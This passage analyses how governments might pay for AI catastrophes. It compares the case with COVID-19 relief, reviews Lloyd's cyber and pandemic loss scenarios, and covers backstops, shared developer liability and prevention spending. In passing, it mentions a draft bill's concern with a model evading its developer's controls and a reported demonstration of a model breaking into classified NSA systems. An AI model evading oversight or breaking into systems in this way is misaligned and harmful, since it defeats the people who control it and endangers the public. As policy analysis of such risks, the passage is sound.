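With these changes, the total would be about $15 trillion, close to the original. Cutler himself later said that $16 trillion looked about right. But health would make up almost nine-tenths of the loss instead of about half. (There is some double counting, since the new figure for lasting illness includes lost earnings that also reduce GDP.)

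### Which losses the relief money replaced

Federal agencies spent $4.51 trillion under the six relief laws, or 28 percent of Cutler and Summers's total. That percentage is a poor measure of what any victim received, because the great majority of the money went to people and organisations that had lost income.

| Loss | Estimate in 2020 | Rough figure from later data | What the federal government paid |
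|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $7.6 trillion by 2030 | Under $2 trillion by the end of 2022 | $861 billion in direct payments, $687 billion in unemployment benefit, $828 billion through business loan programmes |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | At least $7.7 trillion | Up to $9,000 towards each funeral |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | $3.8 trillion | Ordinary disability benefits, but no special fund |
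| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | No comparable figure | Some money for treatment, but no compensation |

By May 2020, the US had lost more than 23 million jobs, about 15 percent of February's employees, according to OMB, the White House budget office. Congress extended unemployment benefits for people who had used up their ordinary weeks and added a flat $600 a week, which made the payments generous but poorly matched to lost wages. A worker who had earned $600 a week and qualified for $300 in ordinary benefits received $900. Someone who had earned $2,000 and qualified for $500 received $1,100, a little more than half of the lost wage.

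The aid covered businesses' losses less completely. A forgivable loan was normally worth about two and a half months of payroll, and it did not replace lost profit. An owner who closed for good in the second year could easily have lost everything they had invested in the business.

Payments for deaths were tiny by comparison. FEMA's $9,000 funeral payment was about 0.1 percent of the $7 million at which Cutler and Summers valued a life. Some families could also claim Social Security survivor benefits, but those existed before the pandemic.

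People with long COVID also had to rely on existing programmes. Brookings, a research institute, estimated in August 2022 that the illness was keeping 2 to 4 million people out of work and costing about $170 billion a year in lost wages. NIHCM's slides give a lower illustrative figure, equivalent to 600,000 full-time workers, with a likely range of 500,000 to 2 million. Congress had allocated more than $1 billion to research on the illness, Cutler noted, but it set up no fund for patients.

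The United States could have afforded to pay something for the deaths. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's awards for deaths and injuries averaged about $1.3 million. Paying that amount for each of 1.1 million deaths would have cost about $1.4 trillion, or 7 percent of GDP in 2020. Paying $7 million per death would have cost 37 percent of GDP, in addition to the relief spending. The lack of compensation was therefore at least partly a political choice, and few people expected the government to pay damages for a virus. Bereaved families would probably press harder for compensation after an AI catastrophe, particularly if the government had licensed the system or promised a backstop.

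### When there is less to buy

A government that could raise the money might still be unable to replace what people had lost, because money is useful only if there are goods to buy. Suppose households earn $100 and spend it on 100 units of goods. A disaster destroys a fifth of production, and the government borrows to bring household income back to $100. There are still only 80 units. If households try to spend the full $100, prices rise by a quarter and each dollar buys a fifth less.

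A payout of 20 percent of GDP would buy less after a catastrophe that destroyed equipment or killed skilled workers than it did in the pandemic, even if the government could borrow the money easily. The restaurants that closed in 2020 still had their kitchens, and most of their staff could return. Power and payment systems kept working. Households could save part of their relief money and spend it when businesses reopened, although this added to inflation in 2021. After a more destructive catastrophe, production might not recover for years.

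The objection is strongest when production falls by more than people's spending, which doesn't always happen. *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2022) showed how closing one part of an economy can reduce spending so much that businesses elsewhere lose customers and lay off staff.

Their model has a closed sector, such as restaurants and hotels, and an open one, such as manufacturing and accounting. Workers cannot move between them, wages do not fall, and the central bank leaves its interest rate alone. When the first sector closes, customers can do two things with the money they would have spent there. They can buy something from the open sector instead, or save it until the closed sector reopens. If they are more willing to wait than to switch, demand in the open sector falls:

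**demand falls if σ > ε**

Here σ measures how readily people move spending from one period to another, and ε measures how readily they replace one kind of good with the other. A family that cannot take a holiday might buy a television instead or save the money for next year.

This condition assumes that all workers share their income, as if they belonged to one large family. In reality, many of those who lose their jobs have no savings and cannot borrow, so they stop buying from open businesses too. If σ and ε are equal, the first two effects cancel out and only this one remains:

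**employment in the open sector = 1 − (share of workers in the closed sector × share of them who cannot borrow)**

If 30 percent of workers are in the closed sector and half of them cannot borrow, employment in the open sector falls to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 percent of its normal level. These job losses are avoidable because businesses in the open sector could still produce. Paying the people who lost their income would bring back customers without causing a shortage of goods.

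Supply chains can make the fall worse. A closed restaurant stops buying from its wholesaler, which may then cut jobs. If the wholesaler also goes out of business, the damage spreads further.

The result depends on the shock being uneven. If every industry loses the same proportion of its output, there is no open sector with idle workers. People who lose income cut their spending by at most the amount they lost, so in this model total demand cannot fall by more than supply. Extra payments would then mostly raise prices.

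The model also treats the closure as temporary. People have less reason to put off spending if they know that a factory or a skill is gone for good. Demand might still be weak, though. Guerrieri and colleagues cite a separate model by Fornaro and Wolf in which bad news about future productivity makes people spend less today. They set out the conditions for these effects but do not measure how far the American economy met them in 2020.

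### Sharing the loss and buying from elsewhere

A payout can help victims even if it does not increase production. Suppose 100 households each have an income of $50,000 and a disaster leaves ten of them with nothing. If the other ninety each give up $5,000, every household has $45,000. The economy still produces 10 percent less, but nobody is destitute. NIHCM's slides on long COVID likewise treat disability benefits as transfers, not as part of the illness's net cost. The benefits move some of the loss from patients to taxpayers.

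Guerrieri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, larger payments stop raising output before they fully replace lost income. Payments above that level still improve welfare, because they insure people against a loss they could not have insured privately. If a government counts everyone's welfare equally and spreads the later taxes evenly, the best policy is to replace all the lost income.

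Borrowing lets a government delay taxes, but nobody can consume goods that haven't been produced yet. For victims to consume more this year, someone else has to consume or invest less, or the country has to import more. People who buy the government's bonds give up some of their own spending, and foreign lenders can pay for imports.

A catastrophe that cut American output by 5 percent would leave a gap of about $1.6 trillion a year, or between 1 and 2 percent of world output. Other countries could probably provide much of the missing food, fuel and machinery if ports were open and lenders were willing. They could not easily ship electricity or hospital care across an ocean, and large power transformers can take years to build and deliver. If an attack hit most large economies at once, few undamaged regions would be left to buy from.

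A payout is therefore still worth making when goods are short, though the shortage limits how much it can restore. After severe physical damage, a government could still prevent poverty within months, but it could rebuild only as fast as the supply of equipment and skilled workers allowed.

### How closely three AI disasters resemble 2020

Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off an economic slowdown. Insurers could make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism in 2001, when the loss of cover halted construction and grounded aircraft. Pandemic-style support would suit such a slowdown fairly well, since most of the loss would fall on wages and sales, but how closely it resembled 2020 would depend on the kind of disaster.

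**A financial collapse** would be the easiest AI catastrophe to remedy with money. AI trading systems might set off a crash, or investors might suddenly abandon AI companies, but factories and workers would be unharmed. No sector would have to stay closed for health reasons, so each round of spending could create income for any business with spare capacity. The government would not need to restore share prices. If investors lost $10 trillion on paper, the economy could still produce the same goods, provided banks kept lending and firms kept their staff.

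Much of the response could be loans and guarantees instead of budget measures. Cutler and Summers estimated that the output lost in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis was only a quarter of the loss they expected from the pandemic. The main danger is that the panic would spread to government bonds just as tax revenue fell.

**An engineered pandemic** would close similar businesses to those that closed in 2020, but it would mainly harm people's health, which the relief did least to help. Governments would also need to limit contact while making payments. Guerrieri and colleagues show that extra income can send people back to crowded places and spread infection. The same payments do more good when distancing rules are in force.

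Preventing infections would be a better use of the first dollars than compensating for them. Cutler and Summers calculated that testing 100,000 people and isolating those infected would cost about $6 million and prevent roughly 14 deaths and 33 severe cases, a benefit they valued at $176 million. That benefit depends on assumptions about how many people would isolate, but even a tenth of it would exceed the cost.

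In a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, many nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff might die or refuse to go to work. The businesses that stayed open in 2020 might then have to close too. The economy would also permanently lose the skills of the workers who died.

**A long cyber outage** would differ most from 2020 while it lasted. Almost every business needs electricity, communications and a way to take payments, so output would fall nearly everywhere at once. This would be close to a shock that hits all sectors evenly, which Guerrieri and colleagues find leaves no open sector idle. Even if the state could still send people money, it would help little if they could not spend it. In the first weeks, deliveries of food, fuel and medicine would matter more.

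If engineers restored the software and found the machines undamaged, the recovery would look much like the reopening of 2021, and the state could replace lost wages and sales as it did then. If the attack had wrecked transformers or industrial machinery, production would stay low until manufacturers supplied new ones. Even if the government paid every affected firm in full, it would still have to decide which of them got electricity first.

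## Scenario calculations: which AI losses a state could cover

A loss of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of American GDP but nearly a quarter of British or Japanese GDP. If its institutions kept working, the United States could probably borrow enough to pay in full for most of the AI losses estimated so far, though not for one on the scale of COVID-19. A loss of roughly $650 billion to $750 billion would equal all of the UK's or Japan's pandemic spending.

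### Estimates of the loss and their weaknesses

American legal definitions of an AI catastrophe include losses far too small to strain a government's finances. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced AI models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. An analysis by the California Assembly specifies that the damage must be to property and come from a single incident. A cyberattack that stopped card payments for a week might cost shops billions of dollars in lost sales without meeting the property-damage test.

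Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same two numbers to decide when the government may block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the threshold is very high and leaves out other harms, such as AI-powered fraud. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill.

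These thresholds determine when officials may act, so they are not estimates of what a catastrophe would cost. The two numbers are roughly consistent, since the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million, or $710 million for 50 deaths.

Trout and colleagues' worst-case scenario is far larger, with $100 billion of direct damage and several trillion dollars of lost GDP. Their figures for the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggest a smaller economic effect for that amount of damage. In 2026 dollars, they value the deaths at $14 billion and the destroyed property at $42 billion, and they put the total including lost output at about $150 billion, less than three times the direct damage. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would cost under $300 billion in total. A $3 trillion loss would require a ratio of thirty.

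Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster might be worse because, if it destroyed confidence in AI, it could end the AI investment boom and crash the stock market at the same time. By some estimates, AI investment added more than 1 percent to American GDP in 2025, and the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's return since ChatGPT appeared. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

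Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major payment system. They estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States and $200 billion in Japan. Lloyd's announcement gives a loss of $962 billion for Europe but no separate figure for the UK. The global loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme. The $3.5 trillion is an average weighted by likelihood, and the mildest version has about 84 percent of the weight.

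Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32 percent chance over the next five years and also calls it a one-in-30-year event. One of these descriptions must be wrong, because a one-in-30-year event has about a 16 percent chance of happening within five years.

In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's accepts that cyber losses are hard to model because there are few precedents. It also calls the scenario extreme because most payment companies run their own software and may share few weak points. That is less reassuring with AI, since Trout and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. But Lloyd's handles over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums and has an interest in companies taking the risk seriously. The Cambridge centre also produced the older cyber scenarios that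 Trout and colleagues cite for losses in the trillions, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

Lloyd's (2024) projects that a new pandemic would reduce world output by $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. Cutler and Summers estimated the losses from COVID-19 at $16 trillion for the United States alone, a higher figure because they also put a price on deaths and illness. An engineered pathogen could be deadlier than COVID-19, so it could cause even larger losses.

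Human extinction is the largest loss that AI researchers warn about, and it would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

### What each loss would add to debt, interest and prices

The table shows what would happen if each state borrowed to pay for the whole loss within a year. It assumes the following:

- **GDP:** $32.5 trillion in the United States, £3.1 trillion in the UK and ¥685 trillion in Japan.
- **Exchange rates:** $1.35 to the pound and ¥155 to the dollar. These are round numbers chosen for the calculation.
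- **Existing debt:** 100 percent of GDP in the United States, 93 percent in the UK and 200 percent in Japan.
- **Interest on the new debt:** 5 percent in the United States and the UK, and 2.8 percent in Japan.
- **Prices:** each payout of 10 percent of GDP raises them by 1 to 3 percent, the range that best fits the pandemic evidence.
- **Other payers:** insurers and developers contribute nothing.
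- **The economy:** GDP and tax revenue stay the same.

Three rows needed further guesses. The British cyber loss is set at 4 percent of GDP, between the American and Japanese shares. In the extreme cyber attack, each country's loss grows in proportion to the world total. The loss in the last row is $16 trillion in the United States and the same share of GDP in the other two countries.

| Loss | Country | Payout | Added debt, share of GDP | Debt ratio afterwards | Interest a year | Rise in prices |
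|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold | US | $1 billion | 0.003% | 100% | $50 million | Negligible |
| | UK | £740 million | 0.02% | 93% | £37 million | Negligible |
| | Japan | ¥155 billion | 0.02% | 200% | ¥4.3 billion | Negligible |
| $100 billion of direct damage | US | $100 billion | 0.3% | 100% | $5 billion | Under 0.1% |
| | UK | £74 billion | 2.4% | 95% | £3.7 billion | 0.2–0.7% |
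| | Japan | ¥15.5 trillion | 2.3% | 202% | ¥0.4 trillion | 0.2–0.7% |
| Cyberattack, average | US | $1.1 trillion | 3.4% | 103% | $55 billion | 0.3–1.0% |
| | UK | £124 billion | 4.0% | 97% | £6.2 billion | 0.4–1.2% |
| | Japan | ¥31 trillion | 4.5% | 205% | ¥0.9 trillion | 0.5–1.4% |
| Cyberattack, extreme | US | $5.0 trillion | 15% | 115% | $250 billion | 1.5–4.6% |
| | UK | £570 billion | 18% | 111% | £28 billion | 1.8–5.5% |
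| | Japan | ¥142 trillion | 21% | 221% | ¥4.0 trillion | 2.1–6.2% |
| COVID-19 scale | US | $16 trillion | 49% | 149% | $800 billion | 5–15% |
| | UK | £1.5 trillion | 49% | 142% | £76 billion | 5–15% |
| | Japan | ¥336 trillion | 49% | 249% | ¥9.4 trillion | 5–15% |

All three states could pay for the first three losses without much difficulty. The average cyberattack would cost each of them less than a third of what it spent in the pandemic. The extreme attack would cost the United States less than it spent in the pandemic, the UK about the same, and Japan more.

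The cyber rows probably overstate what a government would have to pay, because they count all lost output. A government would not have to replace every lost sale, particularly since Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year.

Full compensation for a loss on the scale of COVID-19 would raise the American interest bill by about three-quarters and the British one by about 70 percent. The price range is least reliable for a loss this large, because it comes from payouts less than half the size. Adjusting the $16 trillion figure for inflation since 2020 would raise it to at least $19 trillion.

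### One million deaths

Suppose an AI-assisted pathogen killed one million Americans, nearly as many as COVID-19 did. The cost to the state would depend mainly on how much it paid for each death.

| | $2 million per death | $13 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2 trillion | $13 trillion |
| Share of American GDP | 6% | 40% |
| American debt ratio afterwards | 106% | 140% |
| Interest a year at 5% | $100 billion | $650 billion |
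| Rise in prices | 0.6–1.8% | 4–12% |
| Share of British GDP, if the deaths were in the UK | 48% | 311% |
| Share of Japanese GDP, if the deaths were in Japan | 45% | 294% |

The $2 million is an assumed award to a family, above the $1.3 million average award from the September 11th fund, which made its first awards more than twenty years ago. The $13 million is close to the official value of a statistical life for 2023. That value rises with prices and incomes, and at the 2025 figure of $14.2 million the total would be $14.2 trillion.

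American courts also award less for a death than regulators would pay to prevent one. The law professor Gabriel Weil says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that this is largely because damages do not count what life was worth to the person who died. The government could therefore pay every family $2 million and still leave $11 trillion of harm uncompensated, if each life is valued at $13 million.

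For one million deaths, compensation of $2 million each would be well within what the United States could pay. Compensation of $13 million each would cost nearly twice the whole pandemic response, not counting any support for people who had lost their jobs. A first instalment of $100,000 per death would cost $100 billion.

One million deaths would be a far larger share of the British population than of the American one. If the UK lost the same share of its people as the US would in that case, about 200,000 would die. Awards of $2 million per death would then total a little under 10 percent of UK GDP, which the UK could probably borrow. At $13 million per death, the total would be more than 60 percent of GDP.

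### Higher rates, slower payments and a smaller economy

Interest on the $13 trillion payout would be $390 billion a year at 3 percent and $910 billion at 7 percent. The larger risk is that the payout would raise interest rates on the rest of the debt. By the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb, extra debt equal to 40 percent of GDP would raise rates by 0.8 percentage points. Once the government had refinanced all its debt, the higher rates would cost another 1.1 percent of GDP a year. Together with the $650 billion of interest on the payout at 5 percent, this would roughly double the current federal interest bill.

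Spreading the payments over ten years would do little to reduce the debt. If the government borrows 4 percent of GDP each year at 5 percent interest, while GDP grows by 4 percent a year, the added debt is about 42 percent of GDP by the last payment. If it had paid everything at the start, the figure would be about 44 percent.

Fixing the instalments at $1.3 trillion a year would reduce the added debt to about 35 percent of GDP, because the economy would grow while the payments stayed the same. But much of that saving would come at the expense of the victims, who would wait up to nine years for their money without interest. The main advantages of paying slowly are that the government sells fewer bonds each year and has time to raise taxes. An extra 2 percent of GDP in tax each year would halve the added debt.

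The same payout would be harder to fund if the economy were damaged. The next table assumes that federal revenue, about $5.5 trillion a year, falls in proportion to GDP for one year. It leaves out the existing deficit.

| Fall in American GDP | Debt ratio after a $13 trillion payout | Interest on the payout, share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140% | 12% |
| 5% | 148% | 12% |
| 10% | 157% | 13% |
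| 20% | 179% | 15% |

Revenue could easily fall faster than GDP if profits collapsed. A fall in GDP also raises the ratio of debt to GDP, most of all where debt is already high. A 10 percent fall would raise Japan's ratio from 200 to 222 percent and Britain's from 93 to 103 percent before either government had paid anyone.

### A state disabled by the same event

All these calculations assume that the government can still sell bonds. More than $10 trillion of American federal debt matures within a year, and the deficit adds about $2 trillion to what the Treasury must borrow. If an attack stopped it from borrowing for a month, it would be about $1 trillion short of what it needs to repay maturing debt and cover its ordinary bills. The attack might also stop much of the $460 billion or so of tax that the Treasury normally collects each month, which would increase the shortfall.

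Investors might agree to wait if they believed the problem was purely technical. The Federal Reserve could also create the money if Congress let it pay the government's bills directly and its own systems still worked. If neither happened, the state would default on some of its promises despite still being one of the richest in the world. It could pay out almost nothing that month, whatever its debt ratio.

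There is some reason to take seriously the risk that an AI attack could disable tax or bond-market systems. Trout and colleagues quote the head of the US National Security Agency, who told senators that in a demonstration Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A demonstration by friendly experts is limited evidence about a real attack on tax or bond-market systems, and nobody has published an estimate of how long those systems might be down. But a government could prepare at modest cost by keeping offline copies of its debt and payment records and passing emergency borrowing rules in advance.

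A longer collapse would also remove the courts and officials who decide claims. Weil treats both extinction and harms that stop the legal system from working as impossible to compensate.

### The case for a capped public layer

These sums suggest that a state could promise to cover AI losses above what private insurers and the industry can pay, up to a limit. A limit of 15 percent of GDP would be about $5 trillion in the United States, £465 billion in the UK and ¥103 trillion in Japan. None of the three countries would be promising more than it paid out in the pandemic.

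Trout and colleagues think the government should ask for something in return for a backstop, such as compliance with security requirements, greater openness or premiums. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce. Trout's earlier proposal, in which developers pay the state a fee for each training run, also uses the promise of a backstop to influence how developers behave.

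Capping what the government pays does not reduce the damage, a point *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes about the American nuclear scheme. If an AI disaster caused $13 trillion of harm and the government capped its payments at $5 trillion, victims would receive about 38% of their losses.

Governments might not keep to the cap after a disaster. If they cannot credibly refuse to help victims, they cannot credibly refuse once payments reach the cap either. Congress could still state the limit in law and specify who gets paid first, which would make lenders and victims less likely to expect unlimited payments.

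### Objections to any taxpayer backstop

Critics of a public backstop for cyber insurance have already made most of the arguments that would apply to AI. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* observes that governments usually step in when a lack of insurance threatens to stop valuable activity. Britain insured merchant ships in the First World War because trade might otherwise have halted, and the American terrorism insurance programme followed a freeze in construction after 2001. Limits on cyber insurance, by contrast, have not led anyone to close a website.

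The same objection applies to AI developers, who are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year with very little catastrophe cover. It is weaker for their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. But these problems mostly cause ordinary losses that private insurers could learn to cover, so they do little to justify a public promise to cover disasters.

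According to Lawfare, reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, could gain by handing their worst risks to the government and holding less money in reserve. Policyholders would get more cover for the same price. Taxpayers would bear the cost, unless the government recovered it through a levy on all policies, in which case careful companies would help pay for careless ones. The government also might not settle disputes about what was covered. Insurance buyers complained that the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston bombing as terrorism, which left it unclear what the federal programme covered.

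A lack of insurance can even be useful, because it gives companies a reason to avoid depending on the same technology as everyone else. Lawfare suggests that insurers could charge less to companies that do this. Such diversification would be valuable because three companies supply the models behind most business AI. A public promise to cover losses from this shared dependence would reduce the pressure to diversify.

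The best reply is that taxpayers are already exposed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists what economists call "charity hazard", the carelessness that comes from expecting a government rescue, among the reasons companies take too little care. A written backstop with fees and safety conditions may cause less of this carelessness than an unwritten one with neither. But that depends on the government charging the fees and enforcing the conditions, and developers would have strong reasons to lobby against both.

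Trout himself favours making the major developers insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it wholly owned, and he warns that a broad requirement covering routine risks would work worse. (He works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the article.)

### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

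Making the AI industry pay more of the bill would also protect taxpayers. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it in full, the others must cover the rest. He bases this on the American state funds that collect money from surviving insurers to pay the policyholders of an insurer that fails.

Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman suggests calculating from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other, share safety tools and form mutual insurers. A large law firm already insures itself through mutuals with its competitors, so rivalry need not prevent this. Friedman would also exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law to remove any doubt that it was legal.

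A developer could become less careful if its rivals had to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. He adds that companies already escape any bill they cannot afford, which leaves victims with the loss. Under his scheme the industry would bear that loss instead, so it would have more reason to stop reckless companies.

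He then weakens the rule by allowing exceptions. For example, if the responsible company were close to an important safety breakthrough, its failure might do more harm than good. The others could then start paying earlier, perhaps through loans it would have to repay. This exception seems dangerous, since every large developer would claim to be indispensable.

Another problem is that the suggested formula relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is. A developer that doubled its safety spending without shrinking would owe the same share as before, so the formula would reward caution only if regulators also found a way to measure it. Rivals may not be able to monitor one another well, because they guard the details of their models.

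As a source of money, the scheme would help most with medium-sized disasters. If the other developers could together raise $500 billion, a generous assumption, they could cover all of a $100 billion loss, 45 percent of the American loss in the average cyber scenario, and less than 4 percent of a $13 trillion loss. They would also have to raise the money just as investors were losing confidence in AI.

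Friedman acknowledges that no developer pays anything unless a court first finds one of them liable. Such a finding is far from certain. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and few precedents show whether the developer or the user is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. A state that relied on developers to pay could spend years waiting for the courts while victims needed money.

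### Punitive damages before a disaster

Weil wants courts to make developers pay punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, because nobody can collect full damages for a million deaths. He told AXRP that the largest current insurance policies pay around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life covers only about a thousand deaths.

One of his examples is a system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1.3 billion at $13 million a life. The second amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, or $104 billion, counting only people alive today.

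Smaller accidents would happen only some of the time, so each award would have to be larger than the expected cost of the risk. If the system had a one in ten chance of causing an accident that led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be ten times the expected cost for the developer to face the full cost of its risks. A large developer could perhaps pay the resulting $13 billion for the risk of a million deaths, but it could not pay the more than $1 trillion for the extinction risk. Weil's proposal is meant to avoid the limit on what a developer can pay, but it does so only for the less extreme risks.

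Even the smaller award would depend on a jury's estimate of a tiny probability. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts and accepts that juries would often be wrong. He argues that their errors would matter little if they were not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. That is a lot to assume when the risks are so disputed. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed ordinary damages. Weil's proposal would require changing at least the first of these rules.

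Weil's approach is attractive because the government would not need to know how to make an AI system safe. A developer unsure about a model would have a reason to wait until it knew more. Weil does not object to safety regulation, but he wants any new law to say explicitly that people can still sue.

Other lawyers would limit or ban punitive damages for AI catastrophes, because insurers are more willing to cover a loss they can predict. Large punitive awards may do more to prevent disasters, but predictable awards make disasters easier to insure against, so which side is right depends on which of these liability is meant to do. Neither approach would leave much money for the victims of a later catastrophe, because punitive damages go to the people who won the earlier case.

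### What COVID-19 suggests about spending on prevention

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the pandemic to consider how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. He observes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. If AI poses at least as large a risk, he argues, similar spending to reduce it could be worthwhile.

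Jones's 4 percent is the output people lost by staying at home and avoiding contact, not money the government raised, so it doesn't measure how much a state could pay out. He also accepts that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent and estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic deaths.

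The rest of his argument does not need the comparison. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. How much of that to spend depends on how far spending would reduce the risk. Jones gives an approximate formula for the share of GDP to spend each year:

**share of GDP ≈ value of the risk that spending could remove − 1/(effectiveness × years)**

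In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent, and spending could remove at most half of it. By the end of the ten years, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so the first term is 0.5 percent of 120, or 0.6. Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. He assumes it is one half, so the second term is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2.

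The formula therefore gives 40 percent of GDP a year, but it is inaccurate for sums that large. The exact solution is 15.8 percent, or 8.3 percent if the risk of extinction is only 0.5 percent. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. One percent of American GDP in 2026 would be about $325 billion.

The result depends heavily on how effective the spending would be, which nobody has measured. If a full year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk, the second term becomes 1 and the best amount to spend is zero. A government could test how effective spending is with far less than 1 percent of GDP, by funding safety research in stages and checking whether each stage produced methods that developers could use.
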